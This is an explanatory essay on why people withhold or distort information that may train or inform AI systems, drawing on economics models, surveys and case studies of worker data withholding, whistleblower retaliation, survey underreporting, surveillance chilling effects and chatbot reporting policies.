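A participant in the ultimatum game loses almost nothing by teaching the AI, but an employee may be teaching it to do her job. Her employer often needs her help, because much of what experienced people know isn't in any manual. Sarah O'Connor's Straits Times column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) gives the example of Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm that tried to use general AI models to pick out information relevant to its investment decisions. The models were right only about half the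 time, and better instructions didn't help. A smaller model that the firm trained with its own experts was right about 85% of the time. O'Connor argues that companies need employees' consent for this kind of training, which gives those employees more bargaining power than they might expect.

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,039 full-time workers in the United States. In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80% said they had expertise their employer had not recorded. Most believed their employer monitored their productivity and communications. Yet fewer than one in ten correctly answered all three questions about how much AI development depends on data from people.

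The researchers then tested what happens when workers learn about that dependence. They made two short animated videos, both showing AI handling customer calls, filing expense reports and preparing slides. Only one explained that AI can learn these tasks from recordings of people doing them. Since both groups of viewers saw what AI can do, a difference between them should reflect learning about the recordings rather than general worry about automation.

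The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the latest version of the study, from March 2026. Its 971 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. This time the video also mentioned that AI could learn from their survey answers. The researchers offered participants a $10 bonus for permission to use answers they had already given. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. Those who had seen it were also less willing to take future surveys at their usual pay.

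The explanation therefore changed the decision of about one person in six, though most people who heard it still took the money. A quarter of the comparison group also refused, so a company can't assume every refusal is a reaction to news about AI.

The 2025 draft found a much weaker effect on a similar choice. When the researchers simply asked participants for permission to use that day's answers, the video reduced willingness by about 3%, and the statistical evidence for that was marginal. The two versions differ in wording and incentives, and the effect of 16 percentage points may not hold in other settings.

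### Paid choices and stated intentions

Participants who refused the $10 gave up money, but most of the study's other questions had no money at stake. In the 2025 draft, the researchers asked how willing people were to demonstrate their skills on camera, write detailed documentation, accept more monitoring, or share work-related messages and AI prompts from their personal accounts. They combined the answers into an index of withholding, which was 35% higher among people who had seen the explanation. A second index, which covered working more slowly and avoiding monitored systems, was 19% higher in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

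The stated intentions concern the knowledge that matters most to employers, but nobody checked whether people acted on them. An employee who tells a researcher that she would refuse to document her work might still do it when her manager asks. She might also be more secretive at work than she admits to a stranger. The paid choice is a real decision, but it concerns answers to surveys, which most participants took as a sideline.

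The paid choice also differs from lying or hiding something, because participants had already answered the survey, presumably as honestly as anyone does, when they decided whether to release their answers. An AI trained on the released answers would receive accurate data from an unrepresentative group, the people least troubled by the idea of an AI survey-taker.

### Bargaining with someone who can replace you

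Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why a worker would withhold knowledge. It has one firm, several workers and two periods. In each period, the firm and the workers bargain over wages, and then the workers decide how much of their knowledge to reveal through their work. The wage can't depend on this decision, because the firm doesn't know what any worker knows. What the workers reveal in the first period trains an AI. In the second period, the AI lets the firm produce something even if a position stays empty, which gives the firm more power in that period's wage bargaining.

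Suppose a worker called Ann produces $100,000 a year, and she and the firm always split the gain from employing her equally. Without AI, an empty position produces nothing, so the gain is $100,000 and her wage is $50,000. If she reveals everything she knows in the first year, and the resulting AI can produce $60,000 a year in her place, the gain from employing her in the second year is only $40,000 and her wage falls to $20,000. If she had revealed only enough to train an AI that could produce $30,000 a year, the gain would be $70,000 and her wage $35,000.

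Ann's first-year wage is already settled when she makes this choice, so withholding leaves her $15,000 better off the following year, and its only downside is the effort it takes. If the firm anticipates this, it expects less output in the first year and offers a lower wage from the start. Ann may then earn less in the first year because the firm expects her to withhold, and less later because of whatever the AI learned anyway.

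Withholding can also hurt the firm. It reduces both current output and the quality of the AI, and under some conditions the damage exceeds everything the AI contributes. Cullen and colleagues show that the firm and its workers can then both be better off if the firm commits not to train AI on the workers' data. Workers would have to believe this commitment, since those who doubt it have the same reason to withhold as before.

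### Who should own the data?

Employees in the United States generally have no explicit right to data about their work. In the 2025 survey, the most popular policy that Cullen and colleagues described to informed participants was individual ownership, which would let each worker sell her own data or refuse to. In the model, individual ownership stops withholding because Ann can charge for what she reveals, but it may still leave her worse off than if the AI had never existed.

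Suppose that Ann's colleague Ben does the same job and that data from either of them is enough to train the AI. If Ben sells his data, the firm can still produce $60,000 in Ann's position without hers. Her data then adds nothing to his, and her wage falls to $20,000 whether she sells or not. The same is true for Ben if Ann sells, so each one's right to refuse protects their wage only if the other refuses too.

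This is an extreme case. If Ann knew things that Ben didn't, the firm would have a reason to pay for her data too. But the more workers' knowledge overlaps, the less their separate rights are worth.

Under *collective ownership*, Ann and Ben bargain together over both wages and data. Without an agreement, the firm would have neither workers nor AI and would again produce nothing. In the example, their wages return to $50,000 each, and together they also receive half of anything the AI adds to total output. Cullen and colleagues find that workers under this arrangement reveal everything they know, and that both they and the firm are better off than without AI.

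The model leaves out disagreements among the workers. An expert close to retirement might want to sell at once, while a trainee might want to wait. A real union would have to settle such disputes and divide the money. The contract that the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won in 2023 is a limited precedent. It prevents studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent, which gives performers some control over training, though less than joint ownership of the data would.

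Cullen and colleagues also considered a ban on workplace surveillance. In their model, the ban protects wages but removes the data needed to build the AI, so nobody gains from the technology.

### Paying someone to finish her own job

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that an employer can't watch its workers all the time. The employer therefore pays them more than they could get elsewhere, so that they have something to lose if it catches them shirking. Economists call this extra value the worker's *rent*. The threat of dismissal works less well if doing the job properly will also end the job.

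In the model, a worker can *shirk* (make no effort and produce nothing), *cooperate* (work in a way that the AI can learn from) or *obstruct* (do the job while preventing the AI from learning it). She loses the job once the AI has learned it.

Suppose, for example, that working takes effort worth $1,000 a month to her, and that a shirker has a 20% chance each month of losing her job. If she shirks for a month, she saves effort worth $1,000 but takes a 20% risk of losing the rent. To keep her working, the rent must be at least $5,000, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

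The firm then installs an AI that has a 10% chance each month of finishing its training if she cooperates. Shirking now raises her monthly risk of losing the job only from 10% to 20%, because the AI can't learn from someone who does nothing. To deter her from shirking, the firm must double the rent to $10,000, so while the job lasts, she is better off than before the firm tried to replace her.

She might also obstruct. Obstruction takes as much effort as cooperation, but the firm notices it less easily than shirking. If the firm has an 8% chance each month of catching her, she is more likely to lose her job by cooperating (10%) than by obstructing (8%), so she obstructs. A firm that pays only wages can prevent this by slowing the training until the AI has no more than an 8% chance of finishing each month. Gans and Landry call this cap the *obstruction limit*.

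The firm also faces a *rent limit*. At a 15% monthly chance of completion, shirking adds only 5 percentage points to the risk of losing the job, so the rent would have to be $20,000 to deter it. At some point, more speed gains the firm less than the added rent costs, so the firm may hold the AI back even if nobody would obstruct it.

In the model, workers don't obstruct the AI's learning once the firm has set its speed correctly. An outsider who found the data complete could conclude that workers' incentives had caused no trouble, when the firm had slowed the whole project to avoid it. The threat of obstruction can also stop a project before it starts. If the AI would learn so quickly that the firm couldn't afford the necessary wage, the firm hires no one, the AI learns nothing, and the job disappears without being automated. If the AI learns slowly enough, the firm might create a job that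 pays more than the worker produces, because she is also helping to build an AI the firm will own.

### The completion bonus

Gans and Landry propose paying the worker a bonus when training is complete. In the example, a $5,000 bonus replaces the $5,000 rent she would have had without AI. Because completion no longer leaves her worse off, the firm doesn't have to raise her rent to stop her from shirking, and she has no reason to obstruct training, however fast it goes. The firm can then train the AI as fast as the technology allows, though the worker no longer profits from being replaced.

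She has to believe that the firm will pay. Once the AI works, the firm would save money by denying that her cooperation completed it. Gans and Landry acknowledge that such promises are hard to make credible. A contract could name an independent test that the AI must pass, but the parties would have to agree on the test before they knew what the AI could do.

The bonus also depends on training coming to an end. The hypothetical hospital in the earlier example retrains its system every year on new incident reports, so the nurses never finish teaching it. Such an employer would need to pay for cooperation while training continues, which brings back the problem of detecting who has cooperated.

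### Where the two models disagree

The models make opposite predictions about wages, mainly because they assume that the firm sets them at different times.

| | Cullen and colleagues | Gans and Landry |
|---|---|---|
| When the firm sets pay | Again after the AI has learned | Once, when it hires the worker |
| Effect of AI on the wage | Lowers it later, because the firm has an alternative to the worker | Raises it during training, because dismissal is a weaker threat |
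| Effect of withholding on current output | Output falls | Output stays the same |
| Can the firm detect it? | No | Sometimes |
| Role of colleagues | Their data can replace the worker's | None |
| Main remedy | Collective ownership of data | Bonus on completion |

Gans and Landry point out that both predictions could come true in the same workplace, with wages rising while the AI learns and falling afterwards for anyone who remains. They also have some evidence for their assumption that output stays the same. In the 2026 survey by Cullen and colleagues, 91% of workers named at least one thing they could do to limit the data their employer records, though the figure doesn't show how many do so. The most common answers needn't make anyone less productive. If Gans and Landry are right, an employer can't find withholding by looking for a fall in output.

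Their model may overstate the temptation to obstruct in a large workforce. If 500 people do the same job, the AI can learn it from the other 499, so a worker who obstructs does little to protect her job and still risks being fired. Ann's data overlaps with her coworkers' data, so withholding hers is pointless for the same reason that owning it is worthless. Withholding helps most when a person knows something that few others do, and a company would miss that person's data most.

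In both models, workers can withhold information about their work from the AI but can't give it false information, so neither model predicts how deliberately falsified records would affect an AI trained on them.

### Photographers who left

The best evidence from people's behavior, rather than from surveys, comes from photographers. In August 2020, the image site Unsplash released a set of 25,000 nature-themed photographs that anyone could use to train commercial AI. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, compared contributors whose pictures were in the set with those whose pictures were not. The first group left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40% relative to the others.

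Unsplash chose the photographs from images its editors had already selected, not at random, so the photographers in the set were probably more accomplished than average. But the two groups had behaved similarly before the release, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school of one of the researchers. The response also fits concern about AI. It was stronger among professionals than amateurs, and almost twice as strong among people with several images in the set as among those with one. It grew in 2022, when image generators became widely known. Everyone on the site was exposed to the news about image generators, so that news alone can't explain why the difference between the two groups grew.

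Nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. Those whose images were in the set were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training on its images. This suggests that some would contribute on better terms, but Unsplash+ offered both payment and protection from training, so it isn't clear which attracted them. Their Instagram activity didn't change, so they hadn't given up photography or simply moved their uploads there.

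Because this is selective exit, a model trained on the new uploads would learn from more of what the remaining contributors like to photograph. Peukert and colleagues found that new images became less varied and less novel, mostly because the mix of contributors had changed. The 2025 version of their paper put the fall in variety at about 5%. For a newer version, Esade gives a fall of about 4% over three years and a 2.5% rise in repetition.

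The drop in variety, a few per cent, seems modest next to a 40% fall in uploads. Peukert and colleagues estimated that the supply of new images would have halved if Unsplash had opened its whole catalogue to commercial AI. However, that estimate extrapolates from one set of nature photographs to the entire site. They also inferred the damage to AI output from other research, without training a model on the changed data.

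When some people stop contributing, the quality of the remaining data can even improve. Peukert and colleagues cite a study by Quinn and Gutt of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Contributions fell after chatbots arrived, but the quality of the remaining ones rose. Those programmers were reacting to a new competitor, not to the use of their answers as training data, so the cases aren't equivalent. Still, a dataset can shrink without getting worse, and a developer would need to know who had left to judge the effect.

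### Meta's keystroke programme

Meta's employees had less freedom to leave the recording programme that the company launched in April 2026 and later suspended. Gans and Landry recount that many feared it would help to replace them, and that more than 1,600 signed a petition asking Meta to cancel it or make it optional. By June, Meta had scaled the programme back.

Nobody has shown that employees distorted any of this data. The public evidence consists of complaints, a petition and concessions by management. Gans and Landry use the episode to introduce their model, but it shows only that employees had the motive the model assumes, not that they obstructed. They objected openly, which the worker in the model can't do, and got part of what they asked for. That is closer to the collective bargaining that Cullen and colleagues recommend, although the employees had no ownership of the data to bargain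 with.

If the software logged each pause that Meta allowed, the company would know when its data had gaps. It would have more trouble telling whether people worked differently while the recording was on. A simple test would compare their keystrokes before and after they learned of the programme, but making the earlier recordings would have meant monitoring employees for AI training without telling them.

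Surveys by companies that sell workplace AI are a poor substitute for such a test. Some report that many workers "sabotage" their employer's AI plans, but the word can cover everything from ignoring a new chatbot to entering false data. An employee who never opens the chatbot adds nothing to its training data, which is at most withholding. These companies also have an interest in blaming workers when a product disappoints. To show that sabotage had damaged an AI's training data, a survey would have to separate these behaviours, and someone would then have to find the false entries in the data.

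## Silence about wrongdoing, mistakes and private matters

An employee who hides her skills from an AI is holding back something she could sell, but people who report wrongdoing or admit mistakes rarely have anything to sell. Suppose a nurse in the invented hospital notices that a surgeon sometimes operates drunk. If she reports him, the benefit goes to his future patients, most of whom she will never meet, while she risks his anger and perhaps her job. If two colleagues have also noticed, each of the three can hope that another will report him first.

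People have similar reasons to stay silent about private matters. Someone who tells a health survey about her drug use helps researchers, but she gains nothing herself and suffers some embarrassment. With so little reason to answer honestly, she can be silenced by even a small extra risk.

### What people leave out of surveys

Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed research on how accurately people answer questions about subjects such as illegal drugs, abortion and sex. They concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design and whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassing themselves in front of an interviewer or getting into trouble with someone else who might find out.

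To measure how much people leave out, researchers need a second source that doesn't depend on candour, such as clinical tests for drug use. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) cites figures from Tourangeau and Yan in which between 30% and 70% of drug users confirmed by such tests under-reported their use.

Researchers can compare survey answers about abortion with records from clinics. *The Impact of Abortion Underreporting on Pregnancy Data and Related Research* did this for the National Survey of Family Growth, a large US survey about pregnancy and family life. In interviews from 2006 to 2015, women reported only 40% of the abortions that the outside counts implied for the preceding five calendar years. *Abortion Reporting in the United States* explains that these counts come from a census of all known abortion providers, which misses an estimated 4% of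 abortions. Any abortions missing from the census would make women's answers look more complete than they are.

The gap does different amounts of damage in different groups:

| Group | Pregnancies that end in abortion | Abortions that women reported | Share of all pregnancies missing from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 18% | 40% | 11% |
| Unmarried | 31% | 41% | 18% |
| Married | 5% | 34% | 3% |

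Married and unmarried women were similarly reticent about their abortions (the difference between 34% and 41% was not statistically significant). But abortion is much more common among unmarried women, so the survey misses nearly a fifth of their pregnancies and hardly any of married women's. A model trained on these answers would learn a fairly accurate picture of pregnancy among married women but a poor one among unmarried women.

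### Small biases can hide large gaps

Blair and colleagues are less worried about sensitive questions than these figures might suggest. They collected 30 years of *list experiments*, in which respondents see a list of statements and say how many apply to them, but not which ones, so nobody has to admit to a sensitive one. Half of the respondents get a list with the sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people it applies to. The results typically differed from answers to direct questions by less than 10 percentage points. People overstated their support for authoritarian governments, but there was almost no sign that they hid racial and other prejudices.

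Most of the apparent conflict is arithmetic. Blair and colleagues define the bias as the share of people who say they have a trait minus the share who really have it. Where people under-report, the size of the bias is

(share of people with the trait) × (share of those people who deny it).

If 10% of a hospital's staff have seen a colleague steal drugs, and 60% of those witnesses deny it when asked, a survey would show 4% instead of 10%. An error of 6 percentage points is modest by the standards of opinion research, but a hospital trying to stop the thefts would have lost more than half of its witnesses.

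For an oversight signal, the share of witnesses who keep quiet usually matters more than the resulting error in the survey's total. Dangerous events are rare, so a survey can come within a percentage point or two of the right total even if nearly everybody who saw one keeps quiet. The list experiment also can't help the hospital find the thief, because it produces only a noisy average. Blair and colleagues found that, at the usual sample sizes, direct questions came closer to the truth overall, despite their bias.

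In their theory, four conditions must all hold for someone to misreport. The respondent has somebody in mind who might care about the answer, believes this person could learn or guess it, believes the person prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer for giving another. A nurse who fills in an anonymous paper form may think of her manager, know what he would like to read and fear his displeasure, but she can still answer honestly because he can't tell which form is hers. If the hospital moves the form to a system that records her login and feeds into her safety rating, she has reason to believe he could learn her answers, and all four conditions hold.

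### Retaliation against people who speak up

Whistleblowers have good reason to expect trouble. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. This figure overstates the danger of an ordinary complaint, because the study covered frauds that became public and would have missed an employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem. But colleagues hear about the public cases, and their fear determines whether they report.

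Workers have similar fears about reporting faults in AI. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. The survey found that 28% of employees had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, and that three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour because they feared retaliation. Some of those three in ten may have reported problems anyway, and others may never have had anything to report. Still, an employer would need such reports to find out that its system is faulty.

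### Why acting on every report can silence reporters

A conscientious manager who responds to this by promising to investigate every complaint can help the wrongdoer, as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows. Its model has three people: a *principal* who can intervene, an *agent* who may misbehave, and a *monitor* who sees what the agent does. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

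In the invented hospital, the director is the principal, the surgeon is the agent and the nurse is the monitor. The surgeon can't see what the nurse tells the director, but he notices when an investigation begins. Suppose the nurse gains 5 units from reporting the surgeon for being drunk, because it eases her conscience, and would lose 10 if he retaliated.

If the director investigates only when the nurse reports something, an investigation proves that she talked. The surgeon tells her that he will ruin her career if one ever starts. She stands to lose 10 and gain 5, so she says nothing. The surgeon loses nothing by making the threat, because he never has to carry it out.

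Now suppose the director investigates 70% of the time after a report and 30% of the time without one. The nurse faces a 30% risk of retaliation even if she keeps quiet, and reporting raises it by only 40 percentage points. Reporting therefore adds 4 to her expected loss, which is less than 5, so she reports.

| | Investigate only after a report | Investigate 70% of the time after a report, 30% without one |
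|---|---|---|
| Nurse's expected loss from reporting | 10 | 4 |
| Does she report a drunk surgeon? | No | Yes |
| Chance that a drunk surgeon faces investigation | 0% | 70% |
| Chance that a sober surgeon faces investigation | 0% | 30% |

The surgeon could try a bigger threat. To silence her again, he would have to threaten more than 12.5 units of harm, because 40% of 12.5 is 5. But he would then have to punish her in 30% of the cases where she had kept her mouth shut, and ruining a nurse's career takes effort and could get him into trouble of its own. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who is too responsive to information shuts down the channel it comes through. A successful policy has to *garble* the information, so that the agent can't read the monitor's message from what the principal does. (Hard garbling does this by altering the recorded answers themselves.)

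Under this policy, sober surgeons go through pointless investigations, and the director ignores three out of ten true reports about a man who operates drunk. Few directors would want to defend that decision to a patient's family. The argument also assumes that the surgeon knows whom to blame. If thirty nurses could have reported him, he learns much less from an investigation about who did, and the director can act on reports more often.

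An automated scoring system could easily make the problem worse, because the quick updates that are usually a selling point can expose the reporter. If the surgeon's rating drops the morning after a night shift with one nurse, he learns about as much about who reported him as he would from an investigation. He would learn less from a rating updated once a year from many sources.

In the model, a lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. When the director investigates every report, a year of silence could mean that the surgeon is sober or that staff are too afraid of the surgeon to report anything. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an organisation can still evaluate its policies using unverifiable reports, as long as it accounts for how the policy affects what people report.

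Adding more witnesses doesn't always solve the problem. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a court that adds up accusations to decide whether a defendant has committed at least one offence. When conviction brings severe punishment in this model, the reports carry almost no information and offences are frequent. This happens because offenders make it less likely that several witnesses each have something to report. If it takes two accusers to convict, a calculating offender stops at one victim. That victim can guess that she is alone, that her accusation will probably fail and that he will know who made it. Hospital software that raises an alarm only after several complaints about the same person would give staff a similar reason to stay silent.

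### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

People may also censor themselves when no particular person has threatened them. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, about the agency's mass surveillance of the internet. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney studied what happened next to the readership of Wikipedia articles that might make a reader look suspicious. He chose the articles using a list of 48 terrorism-related terms that the Department of Homeland Security had given its analysts for monitoring social media.

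Penney studied traffic for 32 months, from before the first disclosures to after them. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that average monthly views were about 527,000 lower after June 2013. That comparison alone is weak, because readership could have been declining anyway, so Penney also tested for a sudden break in the trend and found an immediate drop of about 30%. Traffic fell further for the articles that people in a separate survey had rated most sensitive.

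The size of the fall depends partly on whether the count includes views of the article on Hamas, which were an outlier. When Penney left them out, the immediate drop was 20%, according to Techdirt. Penney also did not track which countries the readers were in. The United States accounts for 43% of traffic to the English Wikipedia, according to Strategic Study India (2016), so most visitors live under other governments, although the agency's surveillance reached many of them too.

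Other events could have contributed to the drop. The Boston Marathon bombings had put terrorism in the news two months before the disclosures, which may have raised the traffic from which the drop is measured. Penney's best answer to such objections is a comparison with articles about US government security forces, which readers would presumably consider safer. Those articles lost much less traffic over the same period, as a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News notes. Security forces were also in the news after Boston, so the comparison removes some but not all of the doubt.

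An earlier study of Google searches, by Marthews and Tucker, found a smaller effect, with searches for sensitive terms falling by about 5%. The two figures measure different things, so they need not match. A person may search Google for car bombs out of habit and then hesitate to open a page about them. Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, and almost none of the readers had any reason to think that an official was looking at them personally.

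Traffic also stayed low for the 14 months Penney examined after the disclosures, so waiting for people to forget about the monitoring may not repair a record. This is weaker evidence about reporting, because a nurse who skips an incident report saves herself some work, whereas a reader who skips an article gives up a little knowledge. If anything, that difference suggests that monitoring deters people from reporting more easily than from reading.

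### Software or a supervisor as the observer

The Wikipedia study can't show whether it matters who is watching. Experiments on monitoring at work can, and they disagree.

In *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an AI appeared to watch them on a video call. Partway through, the observer told them they weren't producing enough ideas. Afterwards, more than 30% of those with the AI observer criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7% of those with the human. People who thought an AI was monitoring them also came up with fewer ideas. The resentment largely went away when the researchers presented the AI as giving feedback to help people improve, rather than evaluating them.

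In this experiment, AI monitoring made people complain more. They complained about the monitoring itself, and doing so carried no risk because they would never see the observer again. At work, the same resentment might lead to a complaint, a resignation or a refusal to help, depending on what the employee could do without being punished.

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans Judge, Algorithms Nudge*, found something closer to the opposite. People said they would be more willing to have their behaviour tracked if only technology did the tracking, with no human involved. They expected less negative judgement from a machine. The two results are compatible if what people dislike is being evaluated. In the first experiment the AI told people that they were falling short, and in the second, with no human watching, people could expect that nobody would think badly of them.

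### Telling a computer

The idea that people may disclose more when they don't have to tell someone face to face has a long history in survey research. In the 1988 round of the National Survey of Family Growth, white women who spoke to an interviewer reported 46% of their abortions, and non-white women 26%. When women could also answer on a questionnaire they filled in themselves, the figures rose to 74% and 67%. The women and the people who would analyse their answers were the same, but the questionnaire let the women report an abortion without telling the interviewer.

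Later rounds asked the same women twice, once through an interviewer and once through a computer that played the questions over headphones. Yan and Tourangeau (2022), in *Detecting underreporters of abortions and miscarriages*, compared each woman's two answers to find those who had probably left something out. They found that women under-reported miscarriages as readily as abortions. Women who under-reported abortions tended to be older and poorer, and to hold more traditional views about sex. The comparison only catches a woman who tells one of the two listeners, so anyone who kept the secret from both looks like someone with nothing to report. (The researchers also used a statistical model that allows for errors in both answers, and it gave similar results.)

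*It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) tested whether this advantage extends to a machine that holds a conversation. Participants had a health-screening interview with a *virtual human*, an animated character that asked questions and reacted to the answers. The researchers led some participants to believe that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did. Those who thought a computer was in control reported less fear of disclosing personal information and less effort to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

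This is strong evidence that people open up more when they think no human is listening. Both groups talked to the same kind of character, so the difference came from that belief. It is weaker evidence that they told the truth, because the researchers measured willingness, emotion and impression management, and had no medical records to check the answers against. Participants also had little reason to worry about what would happen to the interview afterwards.

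### When someone keeps the answers

In Blair and colleagues' theory, a computer helps because it removes a person whose opinion the respondent cares about. It stops helping if the respondent starts thinking about who will read the transcript.

A later study by Lucas and colleagues, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), comes close to testing this. American soldiers returning from deployment fill in an official health questionnaire, which becomes part of their military record. Earlier research had found that soldiers admit to more symptoms of post-traumatic stress when they can answer the same questionnaire anonymously. No interviewer is present in either case, so the soldiers must have been reacting to the record, and removing the human listener was not enough to make them report all their symptoms.

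The researchers then had soldiers just back from Afghanistan talk to a virtual interviewer, and their answers did not go into their military records. The soldiers reported more symptoms to it than on either the official questionnaire or an anonymous version. In a second, larger sample, the advantage over the anonymous version fell just short of statistical significance. So a virtual interviewer may draw out a little more than a form does, provided that neither puts the answers on the person's record. The study did not test a virtual interviewer that reported to the army, which is the arrangement an employer would be most likely to buy.

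Answers in a job interview clearly have consequences. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring and led to 12% more job offers, and 78% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

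Applicants knew that the company would use their answers, and they still gave the AI more information than they gave recruiters. The people hired after an AI interview were also 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, which would be surprising if applicants had mostly invented the extra information. However, describing experience with difficult customers helps an applicant get the job. The experiment did not test whether applicants would tell the AI something damaging, such as that their last employer had dismissed them for theft. The AI also asked its questions more consistently than the recruiters did, so part of the gain may come from better interviewing rather than trust.

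The results on AI assessment in earlier sections point the other way. Goergen and colleagues found that people who expected an AI to judge them changed their usual self-descriptions more than people who expected a human. Those people had a goal and a theory about which answers the AI would favor, while the people Lucas and colleagues interviewed had neither. An experiment could settle the matter by varying both the listener (human or machine) and what happens to the answers (deleted, or passed to someone with power over the respondent), then checking the answers against a record. Until someone runs it with questions about mistakes or misconduct, machines' advantage over human listeners is well supported for private answers with no consequences, but doubtful for a nurse whose rating depends on what she says.

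### Chatbots and the police

Many people now tell chatbots things they would tell no one else. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detect a ChatGPT user planning to hurt other people, a small team of human reviewers reads the conversation. If the reviewers judge that there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

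The policy became controversial for the opposite reason in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police, because it saw no sign of a credible and imminent plan. Under pressure from the Canadian government, the company loosened its criteria so that it could report a user to the police even if the user had not named a target, a method and a time. It said it would report the same account under the new rules.

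A lower threshold for reporting users catches more people who were never going to hurt anyone, such as a man who wants help with intrusive thoughts about violence. He is also the user most likely to change what he types. Someone with a real plan can do the same, or switch to an open-weight model on his own computer, where his conversations aren't reported to anyone. A stricter policy could therefore reduce the number of alarming conversations without reducing the number of people with violent thoughts or plans.

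Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what users stopped telling ChatGPT after either announcement. A researcher could use Penney's method to count conversations on sensitive subjects before and after each date, and compare them with conversations on subjects that no one would think to hide. But while Wikipedia publishes its traffic figures, only OpenAI has the logs of its chats. Even a clear fall in sensitive conversations would be hard to interpret, because news of a shooting changes what people want to talk about at the same time as the rules change.

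Saha's prediction that people will grow guarded with chatbots is thus still unconfirmed. Heavy use of chatbots for personal problems does not disprove it, since a person can talk to a chatbot every day and still leave out one subject. Such omissions would affect training as well as police work. A developer teaching a model how to respond to someone with violent thoughts would have fewer real examples, and they would come disproportionately from people who had not heard of the policy or didn't care about it.

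### The survey of silent AI workers

The people who build AI systems are best placed to notice dangerous faults in them. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety concerns in internal meetings. The figure comes from a survey that Movchan Agency published on its own blog.

The question was broader than the headline. Respondents said whether they had ever stayed quiet in a meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky. The 82% would include both an engineer who kept quiet while her boss exaggerated a product's accuracy and one who hid evidence that a model was dangerous. The question also covers a whole career, so one meeting is enough to count. The 54% who said it had happened more than once are a better guide to regular silence, though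 that figure includes the same mixture of concerns.

According to Mousicos, 72% of respondents also said they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI development. That might be the true mood of the industry, or the survey might have attracted people who were already worried. To judge the percentages, a reader would need to know how many people answered, how the agency found them and how it confirmed that they worked on AI. Without those details, the survey supports the statement that some AI workers keep concerns to themselves out of fear, but not an estimate of how many.

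Asked about reasons for silence, 42% of respondents named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% named fear of losing equity, meaning their shares in the company. These fears are at least plausible. Until 2024, according to The Information, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group based in Berlin, campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Other companies have published such policies and supported legal protection for whistleblowers, so an employee's risk depends a good deal on where she works.

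AIWI has also surveyed people in the industry, and paid more attention to why someone might not answer. Its questionnaire collects no IP addresses or other metadata, makes every question optional, and suggests that people use their own device and a private network. These precautions remove the second of Blair and colleagues' four conditions, the belief that an employer could find out what someone said.

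When a survey deliberately collects no information about its respondents, it is hard to confirm that they work at an AI company or that each of them answered only once. Because participation is voluntary, the most frightened employees may stay away while the angriest take part. Those tendencies bias the result in opposite directions, by amounts that can't be determined from the answers. An AI company could get a better figure by running a list experiment on its whole staff, which would protect each employee without relying on volunteers, but it would then have to publish the result.

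## What retraining does with distorted reports

Most of the experiments in the earlier sections cover a single round. A developer who retrains the system on the changed reports starts another round, because the new model gives people new reasons to adjust what they report. Over several rounds, the errors could grow, shrink or level off. Computer scientists and economists have worked out when each outcome occurs, at least under simple assumptions about how people react.

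### Data that depends on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes how a model can change the data it is later trained on, which developers usually assume comes from a fixed source. In the paper, θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *D*(θ) stands for the data that people produce once that model is in use. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default, the bank charges her more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank's next dataset may then contain a default that its last model helped to cause.

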